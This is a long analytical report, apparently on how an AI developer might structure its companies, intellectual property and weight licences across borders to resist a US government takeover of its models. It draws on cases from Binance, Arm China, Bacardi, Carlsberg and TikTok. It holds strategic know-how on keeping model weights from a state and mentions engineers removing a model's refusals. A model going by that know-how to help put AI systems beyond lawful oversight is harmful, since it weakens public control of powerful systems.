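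Before any criminal charges were filed, Kevin O'Brien, a former federal prosecutor, told Fortune (2023) that Zhao had made the business "complex and difficult for regulators to track". Legal experts told the magazine that his connections to dozens of companies could themselves expose him to liability. In November 2023 the Cayman company pleaded guilty to violating money-laundering, money-transmission and sanctions laws and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Zhao, who lived in the United Arab Emirates, flew to Seattle to plead guilty to a money-laundering compliance offence and stepped down as chief executive. He later served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

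A judge let most of the SEC's case against Binance proceed in June 2024, but the agency dropped it in May 2025 under new leadership, so no court has decided whether Binance carried out the Tai Chi plan. If it did, the plan failed at its main purpose, since prosecutors pursued the parent company directly. They could do so because Binance wanted American customers and its founder wanted to settle. A developer that offered the government a small American affiliate to supervise, while making its real decisions elsewhere, would have the same weakness for as long as its executives and customers were within the government's reach.

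### Arm China

The British chip designer Arm sold a majority stake in its Chinese unit in 2018. Caixin (2020) reported that by June 2020 Arm held 49 per cent of the unit and investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu held the rest. That month the unit's board voted seven to one to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest. Both main shareholders wanted him removed, but he stayed in the post.

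Wu effectively went on running Arm's China unit for nearly two years because he kept the company seal, which authorises a company's official documents in China (TechNode, 2022). eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO* describes him taking the unit in an increasingly independent direction during that time. Arm needed the unit to sell its designs in China, so cutting off the supply would have hurt Arm too.

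The shareholders regained control in April 2022 without Wu's cooperation. They sought new registration documents and a new seal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. Arm (2022) announced with Hopu and SoftBank, Arm's owner, that the board had then appointed two chief executives and that the Shenzhen authorities had registered one of them as the company's legal representative, the person who can act in its name. ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* reported days later that Wu still refused to go, but by then the local records named one of his replacements as legal representative.

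Arm China's owners took 22 months after a board vote to gain control of the company, even though nobody had designed it to resist them and no government opposed them. A similar delay would ruin a government's plan to use a captured model, because at the recent rate of progress the model would by then be about 26 points behind the best one on Epoch AI's index.

An Irish court would probably not let a dismissed director hold out that long. In the example group, the closest equivalent to Wu's seal is the key that decrypts the backup in Dublin. Whoever has the key can refuse to hand it over after losing the job, and no registry can issue a replacement.

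## Holding the intellectual property in another country

The example group's Irish company got its rights by assignment, a signed document that transfers property from one company to another. The assignment gave the Dublin company legal title, along with the right to collect royalties, grant licences and sue anyone who uses the models without a licence. Transferring title doesn't require moving any files abroad, so the working copies stayed on the American servers and the engineers stayed where they were.

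### The legal status of model weights

Model weights have no form of intellectual property of their own, so a developer has to rely on older kinds.

Trade secret law fits model weights best. American federal law protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on well-guarded servers meet that description. But the protection ends if the weights become generally known, and it does not stop a rival from training an equivalent model. The federal statute also counts anyone with a licence in a secret as an owner, so the American operating company has a claim as well as the Irish company that holds title. The EU directive that Ireland applies protects whoever lawfully controls the secret. The Irish company formally controls the weights, but its few lawyers and administrators would not know who logs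 in to the American servers.

Copyright covers the training code, which people wrote. It is doubtful that it covers the weights, because a program calculates them and American copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The question remains open in 2026. A developer could argue that engineers are the authors because they choose the data and the training settings, although they do not choose the weights themselves. Irish law may offer more protection, because the Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 covers computer-generated works and treats whoever made the arrangements for creating them as the author. However, the Irish provision may have little effect, because EU case law requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation.

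A patent can protect a training method but probably not the resulting weights. In *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), the US appeals court that hears patent cases held that a collection of data is not patentable in itself. Patent offices normally publish an application after 18 months, so a developer has to disclose the method to patent it.

All these rights are national, so the Irish company owns a bundle of American rights, Irish rights and others.

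### Cost-sharing agreements and the buy-in

Technology companies developed this way of separating ownership from engineering to pay less tax. The U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) describes one example in detail. Facebook, now Meta, chose Dublin for its international headquarters in 2008, partly for the workforce and nearby markets and partly to lower its worldwide tax rate. In 2010 the American parent and its Irish subsidiary signed a cost-sharing agreement, under which affiliates split the cost of developing technology and each owns the results in its own part of the world.

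If the example group signed a similar agreement, it would work as follows, with invented figures:

1. The companies divide the world. The operating company keeps the United States and Canada, and the Irish company takes everywhere else.
2. The Irish company pays for the existing technology it will build on, which is called the buy-in. Suppose its future sales, after running costs, are worth $60 billion today, and its share of future development will cost $35 billion. That leaves $25 billion. If it only sold access to the models under an ordinary licence, it would make $5 billion. The buy-in is the difference, $20 billion.
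3. Each year the companies share development costs in proportion to the benefits they expect. If the Irish company expects 40 per cent of the benefits and development costs $10 billion, it pays $4 billion.
4. Each company owns the new models in its own territory without paying the other again.

Most of the argument is about the buy-in, which Facebook valued at $6.3 billion and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) at $19.945 billion. Some of the gap came from $1.9 billion of revenue forecast for 2013. Mark Zuckerberg had told his finance staff to add it to reach a target of $10 billion, although nobody knew what product would earn it. The two sides also disagreed about how heavily to discount future income. The IRS's expert used a rate of 14.44 per cent, at which a payment of $10 billion due in five years, for example, is worth $5.1 billion today. The judge preferred 17.7 per cent, which reduces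 that value to $4.4 billion. She also left out the $1.9 billion of forecast revenue. Using her ruling, Facebook calculated a buy-in of about $7.79 billion and the IRS about $8.24 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025). An AI developer's forecasts would be at least as speculative, and the sums could be larger.

The dispute continues 16 years after the agreement. The IRS has demanded another $16 billion in tax and penalties for 2017 to 2019 (TaxProf Blog, *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court*, 2025). Meta says the earlier ruling settled the matter, which the IRS denies (Moses, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*, 2026). The IRS also wants the shared costs to include employees' stock options, which would add roughly $3 billion to Meta's income for 2017 and 2018 (Moses, *Meta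 Must Share Option Costs Post-Altera, IRS Says*, 2026). AI developers pay their researchers largely in shares, so they would face the same demand.

An agreement like Facebook's would do little to hinder a takeover by the US government, because the operating company would keep the American rights. In the example group, by contrast, the Irish company owns the rights everywhere, and the operating company does research for a fee.

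### Tests of who does the development work

Suppose the Irish company collects $15 billion a year in royalties. It pays the operating company $11 billion for research (the $10 billion cost plus 10 per cent) and keeps the remaining $4 billion. A tax inspector will ask how a company staffed by a handful of lawyers and administrators earned $4 billion.

Many countries follow guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, under which tax inspectors examine which companies develop, enhance, maintain, protect and exploit the technology. Legal title alone does not entitle a company to the profit. If the Irish company only provides money, and nobody there can judge or manage the risks of the research, it should earn no more than a risk-free return. At 4 per cent on $11 billion, that is $440 million. The inspector would attribute the other $3.56 billion to the companies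 whose people did the work.

The Facebook judge applied different rules but also looked at what each side had contributed. The Irish holding company had no employees and gave the Cayman Islands as its place of management. Its subsidiary had 171 people in advertising sales, user operations and other support work. Facebook argued that the Irish side had also contributed a tool for importing users' contacts. But the American parent had bought the firm that made the tool and recorded the purchase in its accounts. The companies signed the papers transferring the tool to Ireland in December 2010, with an effective date of March. The judge found that only the parent had contributed significant technology. A developer that signed an assignment just before a takeover and gave it an effective date nine months earlier could expect the same scepticism.

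These tests decide which company pays tax on the income. They do not transfer ownership, so the US government could collect billions from the group and still not own the Irish company's rights. They do make a late transfer expensive, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires an affiliate that takes over another's interest in cost-shared technology to pay the price unrelated companies would have agreed. The group can spread the payments over time, however. Facebook's Irish subsidiary paid for its buy-in through annual payments that depended on results. Its royalties and cost-sharing payments to the parent came to more than $14 billion between 2010 and 2016, according to International Tax Review's *The IRS takes Facebook to court over its Irish tax structure*.

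### The territorial limit on confiscation

Courts generally refuse to help a foreign state confiscate property (take it without compensation) outside its territory. The Fifth Circuit explained why in *Maltina Corporation and Julio Blanco-Herrera v. Cawy Bottling Company, Inc* (1972).

A Cuban brewery registered its "Cristal" label as a US trademark in 1957. Cuba confiscated the brewery's assets in October 1960, and all but one member of its executive committee fled to the United States. They recovered the brewery's American bank balances and a debt that an American firm owed it. The brewery's president later assigned the trademark to a new company, Maltina. In 1968 a Florida bottler, Cawy, began selling its own Malta Cristal, and Maltina sued. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the confiscation had dissolved the brewery under Cuban law and left nobody who could assign its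 trademark.

The appeals court reversed that decision. Under the act of state doctrine, American courts do not judge what a foreign government does with property inside its own territory, so Cuba kept the brewery. But a trademark registered in the United States counts as property located there, wherever the owner brews the beer. Cuba needed an American court's help to complete the seizure of the trademark, and the court would help only if doing so suited American law and policy, which taking the trademark without compensation did not. Cuba also could not avoid this limit by dissolving the company that owned the trademark. One judge dissented, arguing that a company that no longer existed could not assign anything. In 1974, after another round in the trial court, the Fifth Circuit held that the owners had not abandoned the trademark and that the assignment was valid.

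The same rule could protect the Irish rights of the example group's Irish company from the US government, but not its American patents, which are property in the United States and within the government's power to take. The Maltina court objected to a taking without payment, so the US government would have a better argument in an Irish court if it paid a fair price.

A state may also avoid the rule by taking a company's shares rather than its foreign property. After Spain expropriated the Rumasa business group in 1983, a sherry company that had come under Spanish state control sued in England to recover trademarks that the former owners had moved to a Jersey company. In *Williams & Humbert v. W & H Trade Marks (Jersey)* (1986), the House of Lords let the claim proceed, because the company was claiming the trademarks as its own property and the court did not have to enforce a Spanish decree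 in England. American courts have been stricter. The Maltina court relied on an earlier case in which judges refused to let Hungary reach a firm's American trade names by confiscating the firm itself. If the US government took the Delaware parent and then voted the parent's shares in the Irish company, an Irish judge would have to decide whether the English or the American approach was more persuasive.

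### Carl Zeiss and Bacardi

The optical firm Carl Zeiss had its headquarters and main factories in Jena, which the Allies had assigned to the Soviet occupation zone. According to the Second Circuit's *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. VEB Carl Zeiss Jena* (1970), the American army ordered the managers and about 122 leading scientists and other staff to Heidenheim, in the American zone, in June 1945, shortly before handing over the city. The Soviet authorities later dismantled the Jena works and took 94 per cent of the equipment, along with more than 300 employees, to the Soviet Union. In 1948 they expropriated what remained, including the trademarks. A state-owned firm made Zeiss instruments in rebuilt factories in Jena, while the evacuated managers re-established the business in the west.

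Both firms claimed the American trademarks, and the western one won. The Soviet decree covered Zeiss trademarks worldwide, according to the Southern District of New York's *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v. VEB Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1968), but American courts would not apply it to property in the United States. The court then had to decide which firm was the true successor to the original. The western firm had the original firm's management and most of its remaining commercial assets, worth more than 30 million marks. It sold $56.8 million of Zeiss-branded goods in the United States between 1953 and 1966. The eastern firm's main American distributor sold $6.7 million between 1948 and 1966.

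The American court found that both firms' products generally met Zeiss standards, so losing the trademark hurt the state-owned eastern firm's exports more than its production. Diplomacy also helped the western firm, because the United States did not recognise East Germany and the US attorney general had said in 1960 that only the western foundation should be treated as legitimate. Courts in several other countries, however, including England and India, accepted East German law at least in deciding whether the Jena foundation could sue. An Irish company resisting Washington could not count on such favourable politics.

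Bacardi (2012) says that threats from Fulgencio Batista's government in the 1940s and 1950s, including a nationalization that lasted one day, led executives to move the company's intellectual property, secret formula and yeast out of Cuba. When Fidel Castro's government came to seize the company in October 1960, its officers went to the sales office in Havana instead of the headquarters in Santiago, at the other end of the country. This gave Bacardi a day to destroy the yeast still in Cuba. This is the company's own, rather triumphant version, but the Los Angeles Times' *Bacardi, and its yeast, await a return to Cuba* (2011) also reported that Bacardi killed the yeast to keep it from the government, which its president expected to become a competitor.

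The state soon began making rum in the old plant and sold it as Bacardi, according to the trade magazine Brauwelt. It eventually lost the trademark cases abroad and switched to the name Havana Club. Bacardi already had operations in four other markets, including Mexico and Puerto Rico, so it could keep making rum while it sued. The Irish company has no comparable business to run and would be able only to sue.

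### Why a working copy matters more than title

The Bacardi trademark is valuable because courts stop other people from using it, so a state without title to it in a foreign market has nothing useful there. Model weights, however, work for anyone who has a copy and the chips to run it. In this way they are more like Bacardi's yeast, which the company destroyed because a government could have made rum with it however courts ruled on the trademark.

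The act of state doctrine also offers little help once the state has a copy. The Maltina court distinguished its case from *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), in which Cuba had seized sugar that was still in Cuba. The US Supreme Court would not question that seizure, even though the dispute was over the proceeds in New York. Like the sugar, the copies on the operating company's servers are inside the territory of the state that wants them.

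The Irish company also could not easily get an American court to order the US government to stop using its copy. The federal trade secret statute does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by government bodies. Copyright owners, like patent owners, can only claim compensation from the government.

### What foreign title could still achieve

The Irish company could ask for compensation in the United States. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The court had already held in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) that this protection covers foreign companies. But an American owner would have the same right, so holding title in Ireland adds little to the claim. It may even reduce the payment, because the group would have given the IRS the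 lowest value it could plausibly argue for the technology to keep its taxes down, and government lawyers would cite that figure.

Holding title abroad is more useful for challenging foreign sales. If the captured service earned $30 billion a year, with 40 per cent from outside North America, $12 billion would depend partly on foreign courts. The Irish company could seek injunctions in Europe against the operating company and its distributors. The EU directive allows courts to block goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully obtained trade secret. It is unclear whether that covers answers from a model running on a server in Virginia, or whether an Irish judge would call a seizure under American law unlawful. Sovereign immunity would probably protect the US government from such a suit, but would be much less likely to protect a government-owned company selling subscriptions.

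A government that wanted the model for its own armed forces could ignore all of this, since it would have no European customers to lose. If it planned to run the developer as a business, it might pay the Irish company to settle. If the Irish company had the key to the Dublin backup and could get past American export controls, it could also license the backup to a foreign rival with enough chips to run the model.

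## Licensing model weights between companies in one group

Once the example group's operating company has assigned its models to the Irish company in Dublin, it needs that company's permission to run them. The licence-back gives that permission, and the Irish company can withdraw it. Companies also transfer brands to affiliates and license them back, as the clothing firm J.Crew did when it moved its brand beyond its lenders' reach. AI developers do not usually publish the licences between their own companies, but contracts for software, patents and trademarks show how such clauses work.

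### What each clause does

The scope clause lists what the operating company may do with the weights, such as copying them to new servers or fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task). The scope has to be wide because the company's engineers do these things every day. The group can still withhold the right to sub-license (pass the permission on to someone else). American patent and copyright licensees generally need the owner's consent to sub-license, and the US District Court for the Central District of California applied the same rule to trademarks in a dispute over the bandleader Glenn Miller's name. An operating company under government control could therefore answer the Pentagon's requests itself, but would need consent from the owner in Dublin to give a defence contractor its own copy.

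A territory clause limits where the operating company may use the model. If the clause covers only the United States, the company may not run the service from servers in Europe.

How the operating company accesses the weights matters most in a takeover. The Irish company can let the operating company keep a copy on its own servers, or it can offer hosted access. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers the Irish company controls, and the operating company sends requests over the internet and gets answers back.

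The updates clause covers new versions. An October 2025 agreement, for example, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The clause has little effect in the example group, because the operating company's own engineers make the new versions. The Irish company could withhold updates only if it had its own researchers to make them.

The operating company pays the Irish company a royalty for the licence, which was $15 billion a year in the earlier tax example. If the operating company stops paying, the Irish company has grounds to end the licence even without a change of control.

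Without a change-of-control clause, a takeover usually leaves the licence in force, since the licensee is still the same legal person. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a merger in which the acquired company survived did not assign its contract rights. A change-of-control clause has to define control, and a definition based on share ownership would not cover a government that appoints a manager without taking the shares.

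The termination clause sets how quickly the licence ends. If the contract leaves this out, a judge may have to decide, as in the Court of Appeal's *Zaha Hadid Limited v The Zaha Hadid Foundation* (2026). The late architect's firm used her name under an indefinite licence and wanted to end it. The firm gave 12 months' notice, which the foundation accepted as long enough if the firm had any right to terminate. The trial judge held that it had no such right, but the appeal judges let it terminate on reasonable notice, according to Potter Clarkson's *Of a Dame and the King (of Beer)*. If an Irish court treated a licensor the same way, a government could lawfully keep using the model for months after the Irish company gave notice.

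A group planning for a takeover would therefore include a right to end the licence at once, and courts have upheld such harsh terms. In *Sport Internationaal Bussum BV v Inter-Footwear Ltd* (1984), a licensor ended a shoe company's right to use a brand after the company was late with the second of three payments. The English appeal court held that it had no power to restore that right. Similarly, in *Martha Washington Creamery Buttered Flour Co. of United States, Limited, v. Martien* (1890), a judge of the US Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that offering money was no defence, because the licence had already ended under its own terms.

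The letter ending a licence also has to come from the right company. In a dispute over the health-food brand GNC, the brand's owner had transferred it to an affiliate without telling the licensee, according to the trademark attorneys HGF. One of the main issues in court was which company had tried to end the licence. A developer that moves its models between affiliates every year could easily make the same mistake.

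Finally, a deletion clause requires the licensee to erase its copies when the licence ends. Meta's public licences for its Llama models contain one. In the example group, nobody in Dublin could check whether the operating company had erased its copies, because the servers are in the United States and the government now controls them. The clause would also have to cover fine-tuned versions and models trained on the original model's answers, or the operating company could claim those as its own.

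### The day after a takeover

If the US government took over the operating company but not its parent, the directors of the Irish company that licenses the model weights to the operating company would still answer to the parent. They could end the licence the next day.

If the operating company has local copies of the weights, customers notice no immediate change when it loses its licence. Its engineers can still fine-tune the model, including to remove its refusals, and can start training the next model from the current weights. Some large customers may worry about buying from a company with no licence, and distributors in Europe may expect lawsuits.

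The letter could improve the operating company's finances at first, because it would stop paying $15 billion a year in royalties. If the Irish company also ended the research contract, the operating company would lose $11 billion a year in research fees but still be $4 billion a year better off until a court awarded damages. Ending the contract would also weaken the Irish company's claim to own the next model. To keep that claim, the Irish company would have to go on paying for research at a company the government runs.

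If the operating company has only hosted access to the model, its service stops within minutes when the Irish company cancels its access codes. A service that earns $30 billion a year would lose about $82 million for each day offline. The operating company would still have its engineers and chips, so it could download an open-weight model and offer that to its customers instead.

| Task | Local copy | Hosted access only |
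|---|---|---|
| Serve American customers | Continues | Stops until the company installs another model |
| Remove the model's refusals | Possible if engineers cooperate | Impossible |
| Train the next model | Can start from the current weights | Must start from scratch or from an open-weight model |
| Sell in Europe | Possible, but at risk of lawsuits | Possible only with another model |

Hosted access would be a strong obstacle to a government takeover, but only if the group already worked that way every day. It would have to build the foreign data centres it lacks and make its American researchers run their experiments on servers that its Dublin company could lock.

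### Williams & Humbert and the Dry Sack trademark

The best legal test of such an arrangement is the sherry trademark case that followed Spain's expropriation of Rumasa in 1983. The Mateos family had owned Rumasa, which held all the shares in Williams & Humbert, an English company that sold sherry under the trademark "Dry Sack". While the family was in control, the trademark passed to a Jersey company formed for the family's benefit, which reportedly licensed it back to Williams & Humbert.

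Spain took all the shares in Rumasa and its Spanish subsidiaries by law on 30 June 1983. The stated reason was that the group's reckless borrowing threatened the economy. The law provided for a fair price, to be set by a public body in Madrid if the two sides could not agree. The Jersey company reportedly then tried to end the trademark licence held by the sherry company, Williams & Humbert. The government's managers had Williams & Humbert sue in London for the trademark itself, not just the licence, claiming that the family had improperly diverted it.

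The family denied any wrongdoing. It also wanted to argue that an English court should reject the claim even if it was true, because helping Williams & Humbert would mean enforcing a Spanish confiscation. After seven days of argument, the trial judge decided that this defence would obviously fail and refused to allow it, according to the House of Lords' judgment in *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W. & H. Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (1985, reported 1986). One of the three appeal judges thought the question was harder and dissented, but the House of Lords unanimously agreed with the trial judge.

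Lord Templeman explained the reasoning with the example of a railway. If Britain passed a law taking the line from Dieppe to Paris, the law would have no effect, because the line is in France. But if Britain took all the shares in an English company that owned the line, the company would still own it, and Britain would own the company. In the same way, Spain had taken shares in a Spanish company, and any right to recover the trademark had always belonged to Williams & Humbert. The Spanish law had already taken full effect in Spain, so there was "nothing left to enforce" in England. It made no difference that the family would probably never have sued itself.

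The ruling removed one defence but did not decide whether the family had wrongly diverted the trademark or whether the Jersey company could end the licence. The sherry blog *Rumasa saga part 1* (2012), a weak source, reports that the family's ownership of the Dry Sack name complicated matters when Williams & Humbert later passed to the Dutch firm Ahold. If so, winning in the House of Lords did not quickly return the trademark to the company.

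If an Irish court followed the English approach, a government-run operating company could sue the Irish company in its own name to undo the original assignment. The government would still have to prove that the assignment was improper, which would be harder than in the sherry case. Rumasa's subsidiary allegedly lost its trademark to a company outside Rumasa, for the family's benefit, whereas the models in the example group moved between two subsidiaries of the same Delaware parent.

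Delaware law generally allows a parent to have its wholly owned operating company assign model weights to another company in the group. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), a parent rewrote its contracts with a wholly owned subsidiary in its own favour shortly before distributing the subsidiary's shares to the parent's shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed no duty to the future shareholders. A government that bought the operating company later would be in a similar position, unless the assignment had left the company unable to pay its debts.

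Taking the parent would be simpler for the government, because it could then appoint Irish directors who could restore the licence. A Turkish dispute tested a version of this in the English courts. State-appointed trustees had taken over Koza Altin, a Turkish company that had transferred £60 million to its English subsidiary, Koza, in 2014. The trustees wanted to use Koza Altin's shares in Koza to replace Koza's directors, and the former controller, Akin Ipek, went to court to stop them.

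In 2021 a High Court judge applied the sherry ruling and found for the trustees, in a judgment published by the legal database BAILII. He reasoned that Koza Altin's rights as a shareholder existed before the Turkish authorities acted, so an English court could respect them without endorsing the takeover. On appeal, Ipek's side argued that the trustees' authority did depend on a Turkish judgment, and that an English court could refuse to recognise a corrupt one, according to the appeal decision on The National Archives website. The appeal court rejected the judge's reasoning but still dismissed the appeal, according to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court.

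So a government may need to defend how it took control, especially if it relies on a court order that looks political. The Koza litigation began in 2016, and the appeal court ruled in 2022. If the Irish directors could delay a US government for even a tenth of that time, the group would have several months to move the backup or license it to someone else.

### Carlsberg and Baltika

Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, tried to terminate a licence after Russia took over its breweries there. Its Russian subsidiary, Baltika, had eight breweries and more than 8,000 workers, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2023 a presidential decree put Baltika under the "temporary management" of Russia's property agency. ESM Magazine's *Brewer Carlsberg Ends License Agreements In Russia* reported that Carlsberg kept legal title to its shares, so a change-of-control clause triggered only by a change in share ownership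 might not have applied.

In October Carlsberg ended the licences under which Baltika made and sold all the group's products. Baltika could use up existing stock and materials until 1 April 2024. Carlsberg said it saw no way to negotiate an exit and would not be "forced into a deal on unacceptable terms".

The termination had less effect than it might have, because Carlsberg had already stopped making Carlsberg and Tuborg beer in Russia in protest at the invasion of Ukraine. Baltika was still selling other Carlsberg-owned brands, according to Brauwelt's *Carlsberg terminates all licensing agreements with Baltika in Russia*. Baltika also kept the breweries and the people who knew the recipes.

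inside.beer's *Denmark/Russia* reported that Baltika asked a St Petersburg court to forbid Carlsberg from starting legal proceedings. Since 2020, Russian law has let companies under foreign sanctions request such orders against lawsuits abroad. Russian courts reportedly also sided with Baltika over its right to keep using the brands. A Danish judgment would have done little to stop a Russian brewery from selling beer to Russian shops.

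In December 2024 Carlsberg sold its Baltika shares for about $320 million to a company owned by two of the brewery's employees, in a deal that also settled the lawsuits. The brands may have given Carlsberg bargaining power, but it did not get the breweries back. A government using a captured AI model at home would have an even easier time than Russia did, since it would not need customers to recognise a brand name.

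### TikTok's licence from ByteDance

The recommendation algorithm of the video app TikTok is closer to an AI model, and the US government wanted to keep a foreign company out. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban. The companies completed a deal in January 2026, and a new joint venture took over data security and content moderation for more than 200 million American users, while TikTok's existing US companies kept advertising and shopping, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026).

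ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent of the joint venture. The statute treats a company as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 per cent. Lv (2026) pointed out in *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* that ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder. The software company Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, hold 15 per cent each. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board.

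In a December 2025 memo, TikTok's chief executive said ByteDance would keep the algorithm's intellectual property and license it to the joint venture for a fee, though Trivium China noted that the January announcement left the ownership unclear. China has its own reason to prefer a licence, because its export rules have covered recommendation technology since 2020.

It is doubtful that this arrangement fits the statute. A qualifying sale must rule out any operational relationship with the former owner, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". But TikTok says the joint venture will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, then test and update it, with the system stored in Oracle's American cloud. If ByteDance only handed over a copy and collected its fee, it would arguably not be cooperating in the algorithm's operation. Under the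 statute, the president decides whether a sale qualifies, and Donald Trump decided in September 2025 that this one did.

Critics doubt that the joint venture can operate independently. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing can still influence what the app shows. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* says that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it on its own authority or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. It also acknowledges that many details are not public. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observed that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

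The dispute depends on who can write and install the next version. If the joint venture's engineers can rebuild the algorithm from the copy they have, ByteDance's ownership mostly entitles it to money, but if they depend on code from Beijing, ByteDance keeps real influence despite holding less than a fifth of the shares. A government that took over the example group's operating company would be in the stronger position, because the engineers who write the updates already work there.

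### How a state can override the licence

American courts rarely order compulsory licences, and do so mainly when an owner withholds a patent, misuses it or tries to monopolise a market, according to Pierce Law's *Recent Developments & Trends* (2001). World trade rules allow compulsory licences for patents but forbid them for trademarks, so Russia could not lawfully have imposed one on Carlsberg's brands. In 2022 Russia set compensation at zero for government use of patents whose owners came from countries it called unfriendly.

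The US government rarely needs a court to order a patent licence for its own work, because section 1498 lets it use patented inventions and pay compensation. The statute also covers contractors who use an invention for the government with its authorisation. A state-run operating company could therefore use the Irish company's American patents to serve the Pentagon, but not to sell the same service to the public. The government can also benefit from merely threatening to use this power. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, officials considered overriding Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government by nearly half.

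Ending a patent licence gives the owner little leverage over the US government. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (2000), an appeals court found that the government had broken its licence by telling Dow it would never pay royalties. An owner in that position can end the licence, but the government can keep using the invention and pay compensation under section 1498 instead of royalties.

An American court could also decline to enforce the Irish company's termination. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who wins a case is not automatically entitled to an order stopping the infringement. The judge must consider the public interest, among other factors, and may award money instead. If the government said the armed forces relied on the model, a judge would probably be reluctant to order it switched off.

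These powers give the government legal permission, but not a copy of the weights. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its vaccine patents during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing know-how. The South African company Afrigen had to work out its own version from public information, and did not announce its first laboratory batches until early 2022. An operating company with only hosted access would be in much the same position, because it could use the patented methods but would not have the weights.

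A court order to keep supplying the service would help more, but judges dislike ordering a company to run a business against its will. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because a court would have had to keep supervising compliance. An Irish court could raise the same objection if asked to make the Irish company host a model for a government-run affiliate, unless a statute already required affiliates to keep supplying services after a takeover. Without such a statute, the US government would do better to order the Delaware parent's executives to have the weights delivered, or to keep the operating company's engineers and train a replacement model.

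## Moving the company's legal home

In May 1940, as German troops invaded the Netherlands, the lamp and radio maker Philips used a Dutch law from the previous month to move its legal seat from Eindhoven to Curaçao, a Dutch colony in the Caribbean. Anton Philips and several other senior figures escaped and ran the overseas businesses from the United States. The move to Curaçao happened only on paper, but it gave them a strong claim to be the company's lawful management, whatever happened in Eindhoven.

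Philips had also put its British and American businesses into trusts. Trustees in each country held the voting rights, so even if the Germans captured the parent company, they could not use its shares to control the businesses abroad. The trusts also gave the Allies less reason to seize the businesses as enemy property, as the US government did with General Aniline in 1942.

Germany still took over the factories in Eindhoven. The occupiers appointed administrators and had the factories make equipment for the German armed forces, and the Royal Air Force bombed the factories in December 1942. The new seat and the trusts therefore protected only the assets that were already abroad. They also created a lasting problem, because the American business grew used to independence. In the late 1970s it declined to sell Philips's own video recorder and sold one made by a Japanese rival.

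Philips was escaping an invader, and the countries that sheltered its businesses wanted it to succeed. An American developer that moved its parent company abroad would be leaving its own lawful government in peacetime, so a foreign court would have less reason to take its side.

### Three ways to move a parent abroad

Redomiciliation means moving the legal home of a company or its parent to another jurisdiction. The most direct method changes the law that governs the company, which remains the same legal entity with the same contracts, debts and subsidiaries. Delaware lets companies leave this way, and Singapore has accepted them since 2017.

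Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, wherever their owner lives, so the US government could take the shares of the example group's Delaware parent, and with them control of the whole group, without going abroad. If the parent became a Singapore company, the government would need a Singapore court's help to replace its directors. The government could still take the shares in the operating company, which would remain American, but that would not give it the votes in the Irish company. The move would achieve even less if the parent's executives stayed in California, because the government could order them to use their authority over the Irish company.

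A group can also insert a new foreign parent above the old one. The shareholders swap their shares in the Delaware company for shares in a new Singapore company, which then owns the Delaware company. This gives limited protection, because the Delaware company still owns the Irish one. A government that took the Delaware company's shares from the new parent would also gain voting control of the Irish company. To prevent that, the group would also have to transfer the Irish company to the new parent, and the tax authorities would require the transfer to be made at a fair price. The swap wouldn't save much tax either, because American tax law generally treats a new foreign parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it, and after a simple swap they own all of it.

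The third method splits the group by country, so that each part has its own owners, staff and systems. Yandex, the Russian search company, did a version of this in 2024, when its Dutch parent sold the Russian business. A split leaves no common parent for a government to give orders to, but it is the most expensive method because the parts have to stop sharing research. If the example group split into an American and a European developer, the US government could still take a complete AI developer, and the split would only ensure that a second one existed in Europe.

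### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding for its user. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022. Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026) reports that more than 3.5 million people applied for early access before the product's launch in March 2025. That spring, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at nearly $500 million.

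The US Treasury then began investigating Benchmark under rules that restrict American investment in Chinese AI. An anonymous source with knowledge of the company told AFP that this unexpected investigation was the main reason for the move. Butterfly Effect had planned to send only a small team to Singapore to deal with American customers, but it relocated all its operations. In mid-2025 it laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core people and blocked Chinese users. The company did not comment, but if the source is right, Manus moved more to satisfy the US government than to escape Chinese control.

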